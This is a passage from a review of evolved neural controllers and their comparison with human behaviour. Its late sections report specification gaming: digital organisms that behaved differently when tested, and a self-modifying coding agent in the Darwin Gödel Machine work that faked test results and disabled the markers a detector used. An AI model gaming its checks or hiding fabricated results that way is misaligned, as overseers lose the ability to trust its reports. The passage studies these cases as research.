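The missing record of past paths is more puzzling because, as Zou and colleagues remark, the task seems to require one. A preferred order could reduce the need for it. A robot that always went from path 1 to 4, then 3, then 2, would only have to know which path it took last. The five robots did have individual preferences, but two of them tended to take path 1 after both path 4 and path 3, which could mean that they favoured path 1 rather than a particular order.

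### When the wiring diagram is not enough

All the networks so far ran as software, so researchers could know every rule exactly. Cliff and Noble mention an exception. In 1995 Thompson evolved electronic circuits that used sonar to guide a robot to the centre of a rectangular enclosure. He built them from ordinary digital logic gates, but no clock synchronised the gates, so evolution could exploit the hardware's analogue properties.

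Explaining a circuit by its logic alone can miss behavior that depends on timing. Suppose an AND gate receives a signal at one input and the inverse of that signal at the other. In a purely logical description, the two inputs are never on together, so the gate never switches on. But the inverter takes a few nanoseconds to respond, so each time the signal rises, both inputs are briefly on and the gate produces a short pulse. Engineers normally use a clock to make the rest of the circuit wait until such pulses have passed. Without a clock, the pulses can drive other gates, and an evolved circuit can come to depend on them.

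The methods that worked on the Markov Brain then become unreliable. Its eight rules described everything it could do, but a diagram of an unclocked circuit leaves out the delays that may matter most. Removing a gate can also change the timing of its neighbours, so a lesion may do damage unrelated to the gate's own role. To calculate R, the researcher would have to decide which voltages, at which moments, count as the circuit's states. A complete physical explanation would still exist, and Cliff and Noble are confident that analysis can provide one for evolved machines. In a bad case, though, it could be little more than a long list of delays and voltages for one piece of hardware.

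### The dispute over representation

Beer thinks the analysis of agents like his raises doubts about whether cognitive science needs representations at all. Cliff and Noble reviewed the evolved visual machines of the time, including the Sussex robots and Beer's agents, and reported that no analysis had found one that built a model of its surroundings and then reasoned with it. An engineer could easily have designed controllers that did. They go further than Beer in arguing that "knowledge" and "representation" are placeholders for causes nobody has identified yet, and that such terms have no use once the analysis is complete.

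Cliff and Noble question their own evidence, because most of the researchers who analysed evolved networks already doubted that representations were useful and may not have looked very hard for them. Settling this would require an agreed way of recognising a representation. Cliff and Noble rely partly on Harvey's argument that a symbol needs users. For example, the letters "mast" refer to part of a ship for readers of English and to ointment or lard for readers of Serbo-Croat. They also propose a more practical requirement, that a representation must be capable of being wrong.

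The obvious objection is that the tasks were too easy. Marstaller and colleagues argue that robots without representations can handle only problems that don't depend on past information or other knowledge of the context. They cite Rodney Brooks, who built robots from layers of simple behaviours that linked sensing directly to action. They say his approach stalled at roughly the level of insects. Cliff and Noble had already argued that apparently sophisticated animal behaviour can also come from a collection of tricks. When a fly chases another fly, for example, it relies on the optics of its eyes and the aerodynamics of its body as well as its nervous system.

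The falling-block agents seem to me to settle part of this dispute. Node 6 meets Cliff and Noble's practical requirement because it can be wrong. If an experimenter removed the block after it passed sensor 0 and replaced it with one coming from the other side, the node could stay on and indicate the wrong direction. The eight rules are a complete causal account of the network, but an experimenter who also knows that node 6 stores a trace of where the block has been can work out which bit to flip and what to expect. So the claim that such terms become useless after a full analysis looks too strong.

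But node 6 is far from being a model that an agent reasons with, and Cliff and Noble's survey still holds on that point for the agents discussed here. Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, argues that many intermediate cases lie between purely reactive and purely representational agents. One is an agent whose internal state records its recent actions. If the agent behaves in a regular way, those actions are indirect evidence about its surroundings.

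The results make most sense if evolved networks store information when the task can't be done without it. Nolfi's robot could get better readings by moving, so it needed no memory. The falling-block agents couldn't tell a block's direction from any single reading, and memory evolved. These two cases don't show that harder tasks would lead to richer models, and the maze results are too ambiguous to help much with that question.

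### Which agents pass the test for reasoning

The working test varies an agent's past but not its current sensor readings. Nolfi's robot can't pass it when its sensors connect directly to its motors, because such a network can't store information about the past. The triangle robot probably fails too. Random noise in its units can produce slightly different movements from the same readings, but that isn't an effect of the past. Its feedback loops could carry a brief trace of earlier activity, but in the published account, its choice of the triangle depends only on the current brightness of two patches.

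Beer's agent does pass, as its design shows. Its network is mirror-symmetric, and its speed depends only on the difference between its two motor units. When an object is exactly centred, the left and right readings are equal, so without memory the two motor units would also be equal and the agent would stop. Instead, it scans back and forth across the object, so its internal state must be carrying it past the centre, to the left or right depending on where it came from. But that state might be only a trace of the agent's own movement, as in the corridor robot, and such a trace is a weak form of reasoning at best.

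The falling-block agents pass more convincingly because their task requires them to combine an earlier reading with a current one, and the stored information is about the block. The result for the maze robot is uncertain. Its next path may depend on its last one, but it comes home by different corridors, so its position and heading at the start of the next trip, rather than its network, could carry the information. An experimenter could test this by returning the robot to the same starting position and heading after each visit, without changing the network's state, and checking whether the robot's preferences persisted.

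None of these tests would show planning. The signal that predicts the maze robot's next turn comes closest, but it doesn't show that the network compared alternatives, since a person can also be about to turn left without having considered turning right. Evidence of planning would be that the network simulated the consequences of both turns before the robot made either.

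## Evolved agents and human subjects on the same task

When an evolved agent and a person do the same task, their mistakes are more informative than their scores.

Shared successes are weak evidence of a shared process, because any competent method gives the right answer. Suppose a person and a network each judge 100 tones and get 10 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will share about one mistake and both be right on about 81 tones. If they share eight mistakes, both will be right on 88. Shared successes increase only slightly, but eight shared mistakes instead of one need an explanation other than chance.

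Something other than a shared mechanism could explain this, though. Those eight tones might have been so close to the standard that almost any listener would misjudge them. Or the person and the network might have learned from similar examples, or both might have too little memory for the task.

### Judging the length of a tone

McAuley and Fromboluti (2014), in *Attentional entrainment and perceived event duration*, played people a steady series of identical tones with one odd tone among them and asked them to judge how long the odd tone lasted. According to *What gets your attention?* (2024), a post from Christoph Adami's laboratory, the odd tone had a higher pitch, and nobody told the listeners it would sometimes come off the beat. Listeners underestimated its duration when it came early and overestimated it when it came late.

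Psychologists had two main theories of how people time such sounds. In scalar expectancy theory, the brain has an internal clock that produces pulses, and it measures a tone's length by counting the pulses between the tone's start and end. In dynamic attending theory, a rhythm makes the listener's attention rise and fall, peaking when the next tone is due. *Taking a long look at isochrony* explains that, in models of this second kind, the listener judges duration by comparing a sound with the expected moment, so the sound's timing affects how long it seems. McAuley and Fromboluti took their results as support for dynamic attending theory.

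McAuley, Ali Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then gave the task to Markov Brains, the evolved networks of logic gates. They released the study as a preprint, *Mechanism of perceived duration in artificial brains*, in 2019 and published a journal version in 2024. *The Evolution of Fundamental Neural Circuits for Cognition in Silico* (Tehrani-Saleh, 2021) gives the fullest account.

Each network had 16 nodes. One received a 1 while a tone sounded and a 0 during silence, one gave the answer, and the other 14 had no preset role. A trial consisted of nine tones, and the odd tone was always the fifth, sixth, seventh or eighth. The standard tone lasted 5 to 12 time steps, and a new tone began every 10 to 25 steps. One step corresponds to roughly 50 to 70 milliseconds in the human experiment. The researchers evolved 50 separate populations for 2,000 generations and kept the best network from each. These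 50 networks averaged 98% of the maximum score.

The odd tone always began on the beat during evolution and came early or late only in tests of the finished networks. In those tests, the networks made the same kind of mistake as people, judging early tones too short and late ones too long, and the mistake grew as the tone moved further from the beat.

### How close the match is

Tehrani-Saleh also reports that the networks obey Weber's law, which describes human judgements of short durations well. Under this law, the smallest difference a listener can reliably detect is a fixed percentage of the standard duration. For the networks it averaged about 6%, close to human values. But the percentage wasn't very steady from tone to tone when the published figures were averaged over the two rhythms tested with each.

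| Standard tone (steps) | Detectable difference (steps) | As a share of the standard | What a constant 6% would give (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 6.3% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 4.2% | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 7.2% | 0.72 |

The detectable difference grew by only about a third when the standard doubled from 5 to 10 steps, but it doubled when the standard rose from 10 to 12. Weber's law describes the average reasonably well but does not fit this pattern.

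The thresholds may also measure different things in networks and people. These networks are deterministic, so each one always gives the same answer to the same sequence. The researchers calculated the thresholds from the combined answers of all 50 networks, so the spread comes largely from differences between them. A person's threshold normally reflects inconsistency within one listener, who may call the same tone longer on one trial and shorter on the next.

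With slow rhythms, the networks and people erred in opposite directions. When the standard was 12 steps and the tones began 25 steps apart, an odd tone had to last nearly 14 steps before the networks were evenly split between "longer" and "shorter". Tehrani-Saleh suggests that the difference arose because the people in the comparison study received no feedback, whereas selection gave the networks a kind of feedback. But further runs showed that the networks used a smaller part of their range of internal states for slow rhythms, and that longer evolution didn't remove the error. This suggests a limitation of these particular networks that people may not share.

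### Why the networks misjudge early and late tones

The network's rules were too complex to understand gate by gate, so Tehrani-Saleh tracked the sequence of its internal states. After a few standard tones, a network settles into a loop of states that repeats with the rhythm. In 77.6% of trials, the loop was exactly as long as the interval between beats. The loop represents the rhythm internally, since the network's current state depends on how far through the cycle it is. When an odd tone differs from the standard, the network usually leaves the loop at that step and follows a different sequence of states to its answer.

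Some differences in tone length do not change the states a network passes through. In one network, with a standard of five steps, a tone of six steps produced exactly the same sequence of states as the standard, because at the sixth step the network moved to the same next state whether or not the tone was still sounding. The researchers define inattention this way, so that a network ignores an input in a given state if the input makes no difference to the next state. Ignoring the sixth step did not hurt this network's performance. Odd tones during evolution were never the same length as the standard, so the network could answer "longer" by default and leave the loop only when a tone stopped early.

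The networks ignored the start of the odd tone for a similar reason. The start had always come on the beat, so only the end carried information about the tone's length. The table shows what happens when a network relies on the end alone and the standard tone fills steps 1 to 5.

| Odd tone | Steps it fills | True length | Correct answer | Answer based on the end alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, long | 1 to 6 | 6 | Longer | Longer |
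| On time, short | 1 to 4 | 4 | Shorter | Shorter |
| Two steps late, short | 3 to 6 | 4 | Shorter | Longer |
| Two steps early, long | −1 to 4 | 6 | Longer | Shorter |

The real networks followed this rule closely but not exactly. The state from which a network answered shared more information with the odd tone's end time than with its length or start time. In a typical network, about 70% of the mistakes on off-beat tones came from the same final state as the correct answer to an on-beat tone with the same ending, compared with about 7% at most by chance. An unexpected start pushed the networks onto a different path at first, but they then rejoined a familiar one, so the change did not affect the answer.

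### What the networks imply about human attention

Tehrani-Saleh concludes that both theories of human time perception are incomplete. Dynamic attending theory puts too much weight on the start of each tone, and scalar expectancy theory relies on a clock that uses both the start and the end. Tehrani-Saleh proposes instead that attention goes to whichever part of a signal is hardest to predict.

This explains the networks well, but it doesn't transfer easily to people. The networks ignored the start of the tone because no odd tone in 2,000 generations had started off the beat, whereas people hear sounds that start at irregular times all their lives. Perhaps a few regular tones are enough to make a listener assume the next one will start on the beat, but then the human mistake would come from a short-lived expectation rather than a permanent feature of wiring, as in the networks.

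It would help to evolve networks on tones that start at varying times. If the explanation is right, these networks should use the start of the tone and lose most of the illusion. It would also help to play people tones that start at different times but end at the same moment. A listener who used only the end would judge a late four-step tone and an on-time six-step tone equally long, while a listener who used both the start and the end would not.

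The loop could have a counterpart in the brain. Ravichandran-Schmidt and colleagues (2024) study a model in which ordinary properties of neurons and synapses keep track of short intervals without a dedicated timer. But *A deep reinforcement learning agent trained for interval timing* (2025) reports that an agent developed a timekeeper through training rather than evolution, so the ability to keep time is weak evidence that evolved agents and humans share a mechanism.

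### Finding a partner by touch

The tone task tests one listener at a time. In perceptual crossing, two people have to find each other, and as a pair they can behave quite differently from how either could alone.

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart designed the original experiment, described in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. Two people in separate places each use a computer mouse to move along the same invisible line. A device touches a participant's hand whenever they cross their partner, a fixed object, or a lure that copies the partner's movements from a fixed distance away. The touch feels the same in all three cases. Lerique (2022), in *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses*, compares meeting the partner to eye contact, and meeting the lure to looking at someone who is looking elsewhere.

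The participants had to click whenever they thought they had met their partner. Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, report that most clicks were correct, but that participants were just as likely to click after touching the lure as after touching the partner. Most clicks were correct because participants touched the partner more often than the lure. As an invented example, suppose a participant touches the partner 60 times and the lure 20 times, and clicks after 30% of touches in both cases. That gives 18 correct clicks and 6 wrong ones, so three quarters are correct even though the participant can't tell the two apart.

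Meetings between partners are more frequent because they are stable. When two people touch, both feel it and turn back, so they cross each other again. When one person touches the partner's lure, the partner feels nothing and moves away, and the lure moves too.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. Some think the interaction itself solves the problem, without either person recognizing another mind. Others think each person still judges what the touches mean, and the interaction only provides better evidence. Later experiments weakened the first view as a complete account. Froese and colleagues told pairs to cooperate and allowed each person one click per one-minute trial. People then did distinguish the partner from the lure, and pairs who succeeded together often took turns moving. So the failure in the original experiment isn't a fixed limit of human perception.

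### Evolved partners

Di Paolo, Rohde, Iizuka and others evolved simulated agents for the same environment, mostly with CTRNNs. Like people, paired agents tended to end up crossing back and forth over each other. These simulations supported the idea that a pair can get away from the lure without either agent recognising anything.

The 2008 work by Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka also suggested that the fixed object was a bigger problem for the agents than the lure. An agent can oscillate around a fixed object as steadily as around a partner. One way it can tell them apart is by the length of each touch, because a partner moving in the opposite direction at the agent's own speed stays under the sensor for half as long as a fixed object.

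Part of the resemblance to people came from the designers, however. Sangati and Fukushima (2023) point out in *PCE simulation toolkit* that earlier models were more or less openly designed to reproduce the human pattern of crossing. Many added a delay between a touch and the agent's sensing of it to get that pattern, yet an experiment with people suggested that such a delay doesn't help them coordinate. Izquierdo and colleagues later evolved agents that kept crossing each other without the delay, so evolved networks can produce the human pattern unaided. But an agent that needs the delay probably produces the pattern for a different reason than people do.

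Nearly all the earlier models also paired each agent with an exact copy of itself, whereas two people are never copies. To see how much this mattered, Sangati and Fukushima released an open-source version of the simulation and used it to evolve both kinds of pair. The agents moved on a ring 300 units long, with the lure 75 units from the partner. Each pair had 30 trials, and only its worst trial counted. The score was

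f = 1 − 2d/L

where d is the average distance between the agents and L is the length of the ring. Staying together throughout scores 1, and a score of 0.9 means that the agents were 15 units apart on average.

| Neurons in each agent | Copies of one agent: runs with a robust solution | Partners from separate populations: runs with a robust solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
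| 3 | 2 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 3 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

The separately evolved partners took different roles. In a typical pair, both agents travel the same way round the ring. One moves slowly and speeds up when it touches anything, while the other moves fast and slows down. When they meet, both change speed and end up moving at nearly the same rate, about 2.5 units per step. If one touches the lure or a fixed object instead, only that agent changes speed, so they don't stay together.

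People could agree on such a division if they were allowed to talk, but strangers in the original experiment found each other without one. The evolved partners had fitted their speeds to each other over many generations. An experimenter could test how much they depend on this by swapping partners between pairs from different runs. People can change partners without trouble, but I expect many of the evolved agents would fail at the task with a new one.

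The comparison is also limited because people had to click when they thought they had found the partner, whereas selection rewarded the agents only for staying close. The agents therefore made no judgement that can be compared with the human one. A single neuron per agent is enough for the agents' version of the task, so that version requires very little information about the partner. People may still know more about their partners, and the later experiments suggest that they do.

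### Two ways to evolve a dislike of risk

People often prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff. At least two evolutionary simulations have produced this bias, but in such different ways that observing the bias isn't enough to identify its cause.

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel, Meilijson and Ruppin (2002) evolved the learning rules of simulated bumblebees that collected nectar. The bees came to avoid flowers with a variable payoff, even when they had evolved in a world without risk. Niv and colleagues explain this as a by-product of learning quickly, which is useful when the flowers change.

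A simplified bee shows how it works. Blue flowers always give 0.5 units of nectar. Yellow ones give 1 or 0 with equal odds, so the average is the same. The bee remembers only its latest visit to each colour. It goes to the colour with the better memory 90% of the time and tries the other 10% of the time. After a good yellow flower, it soon visits another yellow one, and half the time that one is empty. After an empty one, it stays mainly with blue, so the bad memory lasts for about ten visits before the bee replaces it. In the long run its memory of yellow is bad 90% of the time, and it chooses yellow on only

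0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

of its visits. Nothing in the bee values certainty. It avoids yellow because it stops collecting evidence about yellow after a disappointment.

The other simulation involves no learning. Hintze, Olson, Adami and Hertwig (2015), in *Risk Sensitivity as an Evolutionary Adaptation*, evolved strategies for choosing between gambles with equal average payoffs. Caution evolved only in populations of fewer than about 1,000, or in larger ones divided into groups of 150 or fewer, and only when the gamble was rare and strongly affected the individual's success.

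Group size matters because selection depends on an individual's share of the offspring. Suppose shares are proportional to payoffs and everyone in a group of N has a payoff of 1, so each member's share is 1/N. If one member instead gambles and gets 2 or 0 with equal odds, that member's average payoff is still 1. But a win also raises the group's total, so the winner's share is 2/(N + 1) and the gambler's average share is 1/(N + 1). This is about 9% less than 1/N in a group of 10, but only 0.1% less in a group of 1,000. The disadvantage also shrinks if the gamble recurs many times in a life, because good and bad luck cancel out.

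Economists usually give a third explanation, that each extra unit of money is worth less to someone who already has more. All three lead to the same choice between a sure gain and a fair gamble, but other choices separate them:

- If the experimenter shows what the other flower would have given on every visit, the simplified bee should choose yellow half the time, because its bad memories no longer last. An inherited dislike of risk should remain.
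- If people read a description of a gamble and choose only once, they have no run of disappointments to learn from. Yet they are often cautious in that situation too, so the bees' mechanism can't be the whole explanation in people.
- If every payoff becomes a loss, with blue costing 0.5 and yellow costing 1 or 0, the simplified bee still avoids yellow, because the comparison between the colours hasn't changed. People who face one-off choices between a sure loss and a gamble often prefer the gamble.

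The last case is a difference in errors that a comparison limited to gains would miss.

### Matching, and the conditions in which it makes sense

Many animals, and people in some experiments, divide their choices between two options roughly in proportion to the rewards they have received from each. Psychologists call this matching. In *The Ecology of Action Selection* (2007), Anil Seth used evolved foraging agents to argue that matching can be an adaptation to competition, even though it looks irrational when one option is better.

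Suppose a rich patch yields 7 units of food per round and a poor patch yields 3, and the foragers at each patch share its food equally. If ten foragers all go to the rich patch, each gets 0.7, and any one of them could get 3 by moving. If seven go to the rich patch and three to the poor one, each gets 1, and nobody gains by moving. Going to the rich patch 70% of the time therefore works well in such a group. Alone in a laboratory, a forager that behaves this way would still split its visits 70/30 and average 5.8 units per round, although it could get 7 by always choosing the rich patch.

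On this account, the mistake arises because the test differs from the conditions of selection, much as with the off-beat tones. But a human subject who matches when tested alone is not necessarily acting on an instinct for competition. The bees of Niv and colleagues also showed a form of matching, which came from how they learned.

### Where a human appearance comes from

In the experiments so far, the evolved agents had no human behaviour to copy. The BotPrize competition, by contrast, scores programs that play the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 on how human they seem. Judges play against a mixture of people and programs and mark each opponent as human or not. In 2012, two programs were each judged human about 52% of the time, while the human players averaged about 40%.

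One of the winners was UT^2, from Jacob Schrum, Igor Karpov and Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin. An evolved network controlled its fighting, but much of what made it seem human came from elsewhere. When it got stuck, it replayed movements recorded from human players. Its designers also made its aim worse at long range and during fast movement, because a program selected only for defeating opponents tends to evolve inhumanly accurate aim. Evolution then found good tactics within limits chosen to resemble human ones. The other winner, Mihai Polceanu's MirrorBot, did just as well by imitating the movements of the players around it, so the result is better evidence of what judges look for than of what evolution produces.

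Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they learn from human text. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, asked 60 people and 14 models which of two equally long events in a story would feel longer. Wherever people showed a known illusion of time, the models tended to give the same answer, and on average they chose the answer predicted by psychology 17 percentage points more often than people did. The models may have learned what people write about time rather than misjudged any interval themselves. Abbood, Fu and Collier (2026), in *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether models could recognise tunes played at different speeds. Most of the seven models that passed a screening test did best at note lengths within the typical human range. But when the researchers changed the speed of the labelled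 examples in the prompt, the models' best speed changed with it, so this apparently human limit came largely from examples played at a speed that suits people.

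## Case reports of unexpected solutions, and how far evolved controllers can be predicted

Besides running planned tests, researchers have learned about evolved controllers by accident, when a run produced something they did not want or had not thought possible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such accounts from the people who ran the experiments. In some, the evolved solution satisfied the scoring rule in a way nobody intended. In others, it exploited a fault in the simulator, or was valid but unexpected.

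### High scores by the wrong route

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, each with a small neural network. He hoped they would develop limbs or snake-like movement, and scored each creature by its average ground speed over a ten-second life. The process produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep going.

A rough calculation shows why. If a pole 20 metres tall topples with its foot in place, its centre ends up 10 metres to one side, which averages 1 metre per second over a 10-second trial. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, and neither needs a controller to fall. The trick was obvious once the simulation ran, and Sims stopped it by giving creatures time to collapse before he began scoring.

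Peter Krcah later evolved similar creatures to jump. When he rewarded the height of the centre of gravity, some runs produced a motionless tower. He switched to rewarding the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. He didn't see why until he watched the creatures. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the "lowest" block high into the air.

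Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that could learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects every generation so that inherited knowledge would be useless. To their surprise, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always appeared alternately, so a network could succeed by reversing its response after each reward or punishment. Randomising the order solved the problem. These networks pass the working test for reasoning, since their next action depends on what happened last. But the information they store is about the order in which the experimenters presented the objects, not the objects themselves.

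### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space. To study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, he tried to block the mutations that made them copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This should have kept copying rates flat, and at first it did, but then they began to rise.

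Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly everywhere else. He then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms adapted by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their copying.

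Suppose that an organism performs such a task with probability p on any occasion. It survives one test with probability 1 − p, and afterwards it gets the benefit on a share p of occasions. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to

p × (1 − p)

which is greatest at p = ½, where it is a quarter of the gain without any test. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times, the best p would have been 1/11, and the gain about 3.5% of the untested one. More testing shrinks the advantage but doesn't remove it. The remedy that finally worked was to follow copying rates along each line of descent and delete any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

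Lehman and colleagues compare the first trick to playing dead in front of a predator. The organisms needed only a program that halts on certain inputs, not any notion of a test or a tester. This behavior would have spread because Ofria's system deleted fast mutants that lacked it.

### A simulator fault and two valid surprises

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. The programs were applying a force so large that its value did not fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, much as a 16-bit counter records 65,536 as 0. The simulator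 then calculated no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, and the programs received a perfect score.

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after being damaged. They first used a simulation to build a library of gaits, keeping the fastest one for each combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed the entry for 0% contact on all six feet would stay empty, but the search found a gait for it, and a video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

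Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real two-wheeled robots to drive to a light. They wondered whether evolution would rediscover the crossed wiring of the two-photocell vehicle, which steers towards the light with small corrections. Some of their robots backed into the light, and others approached it by spinning in lopsided circles. Analysis showed that spinning was easier for evolution to find, because a very large range of connection strengths produces it, while the classic solution requires a delicate balance. Spinning also worked at higher speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

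Sims's falling creature and the elbow-walker both met the letter of their specification in a way nobody had foreseen. They differ mainly in that Cully's team had a use for the result. Calling the first a cheat and the second ingenious reflects what the experimenters wanted, and is little evidence about the controllers' goals.

### What a collection of surprises can show

Lehman and colleagues asked on mailing lists for stories of unexpected results, received 90, and picked from them what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing unexpected happened, so the rate is unknown. The 90 stories could have come from 1,000 runs, a rate of 9%, or from 100,000 runs, a rate of 0.09%. Their claim that such results are common and widespread therefore rests on the contributors' experience.

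There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the version that worked. Most failures of this kind are therefore missing from the ordinary literature. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would help but would still depend on self-reports.

How surprising a design seems also depends on the observer. In *Surprise in Design*, Funes discusses structures he evolved from Lego bricks. Ronald and Sipper observed that these lacked the familiar look that helps people trust an engineered object. Funes accepts that they look alien but expects people to get used to such designs, as they did to aeroplanes. The structures obey the same physics as any bridge, and much of their strangeness comes from being unlike what human engineers usually build.

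Still, a single well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Ofria's organisms show that an evolved program that behaves well in a test may behave differently outside it.

### Gamed scores in systems built on language models

Researchers now also use evolutionary search on language models and on programs built around them. Unlike evolved robot controllers, the models learned from huge amounts of human text before any evolution began, so they are poor evidence of what evolution produces by itself. They do show whether scores still go wrong when the systems being selected are far more capable than robot controllers.

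In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The language model stayed fixed. At each step the system chose a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its own performance, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. After 80 steps, the share of tasks solved on one programming benchmark had risen from 20% to 50%.

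In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the model from inventing test runs. With very long inputs, it sometimes wrote out a test run with passing results without running anything. To detect this, they added special markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool's output. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for avoiding such inventions and one for actually using tools.

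After 150 steps, one agent averaged 1.67 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Zhang and colleagues looked at its code and found that it had stopped writing the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could go on inventing results undetected, so the agent with the highest score was the wrong one to choose.

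The agents couldn't see the scoring code in this run. Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming in runs where they could, which suggests that some of it depends on knowing how the score works. I'm less sure about this agent, because a comment in its new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which could be ordinary tidying that happened to disable the detector. Selection would favor the edit either way. Lehman and colleagues report a similar case in GenProg, which repairs software by mutation and selection and contained no language model that could have intended anything. One mutant program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and all its peers.

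*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several later systems of this type. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. Ofria also eventually tracked lines of descent, but to catch organisms that had passed a test by exploiting a flaw in it. A group of descendants that all exploited the same benchmark would presumably appear very productive.

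### Whether evolution strategies game rewards less

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, claim that one evolutionary method is less prone to gaming than reinforcement learning, the usual way of adjusting a language model to a reward. Reinforcement learning tries out different answers from one model. An evolution strategy tries out different models. It makes N copies, adds random noise εₙ to all the parameters of each, scores them, and updates the original parameters θ by

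θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙ εₙ

Here Zₙ is the copy's score relative to the other copies' scores, and α sets the size of the step. The parameters therefore move towards the noise in copies that scored well and away from the noise in copies that scored badly. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies at a time, even for models with billions of parameters.

In one study, language models trained with reinforcement learning to give concise answers tended to game the reward unless a penalty was added to prevent it, while those trained with an evolution strategy kept behaving reasonably. The proposed explanation is that an evolution strategy optimises many nearby models together, which is harder to game than optimising a single one.

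This makes sense for fragile tricks. Suppose the intended solution scores 5 points in all 30 copies, while a trick scores 10 in the one copy where it works despite the noise and nothing in the others. The trick averages 0.33, so the intended solution wins. But if the trick works in 20 copies, it averages 6.7 and wins. Falling over is a sturdy trick, because most small changes to a tall pole leave it tall.

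The collection by Lehman and colleagues also contains a direct counterexample. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train a player for the Atari game Q\*bert, and the player exploited two bugs. In the first, it repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, which earned points without losing a life. In the second, it finished the first level in a way that made the platforms blink and added points rapidly. The second bug brought nearly a million points, compared with a previous best score of about 24,000.

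The Q\*bert result shows that evolution strategies can game a score, but this doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, who claim only that evolution strategies do so less than reinforcement learning. Testing that claim would require running both methods on many tasks with known loopholes, with the usual penalties in place for reinforcement learning. The results for concise answers are a reason to run that test, but I wouldn't rely on them for much more.

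### Three ways to predict a controller

People can try to predict what an evolved controller will do from its fitness function, its mechanism, or what a person would do in its place.

The fitness function is usually the easiest to obtain. It was enough for the battery-charging robot, because anyone who noticed that the score rewarded staying active for the whole trial could have predicted that the robot would recharge. It is less useful for predicting traits that don't affect the score directly. Early experiments in evolving computer programs rewarded only how well the programs did their task, so the growth that followed couldn't be predicted from the scoring formula. The programs kept getting longer until the runs became very slow, though most of the added code did nothing. The useless code spread because it protected offspring from mutation. In a program with ten instructions that all matter,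 every random change affects something important, but adding ninety useless instructions makes nine in ten changes harmless.

Knowing how a controller works improves predictions about its behavior in new conditions. Once Ellefsen and colleagues understood that their networks were only alternating, they could tell that a random order would make this strategy fail, and it did. But the accuracy of such predictions depends on how well the mechanism has been described. Adrian Thompson expected no effect when he disabled parts of an evolved circuit that weren't connected to the rest, but the circuit performed worse.

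Predicting by analogy with a person amounts to taking the intentional stance. It worked for the tone-judging networks, which misjudged early and late tones in the same direction as human listeners. It would have misled Ofria about his organisms, because a person hiding something from an inspector would notice a change in the inspection and adapt. An individual organism could only respond as its code specified, so changing the test inputs exposed organisms that recognised the old ones, and the new trick required new mutations.

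The analogy fits the search as a whole better. Over many generations, Ofria's population found ways round his rules much as a resourceful opponent might. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to think like adversaries and look for ways to exploit their own set-up. This is good advice for anticipating what selection may produce, even if no single controller is plotting anything.

### The reality gap and Jakobi's remedy

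All three approaches are hardest to apply across the reality gap, when a controller moves from a simulation to a physical robot. The controller may depend on something that exists only in the simulation, and Feldt's braking software is an extreme example.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a remedy that doesn't require a highly accurate simulation, which would take a lot of work and computing time and still be incomplete. The experimenter first chooses a few features of the real world that are sufficient for the task and models them roughly. Everything else in the simulation varies randomly between trials, so much that a controller can't do well by relying on it. The chosen features also vary a little, so that the controller can cope when the model is slightly wrong.

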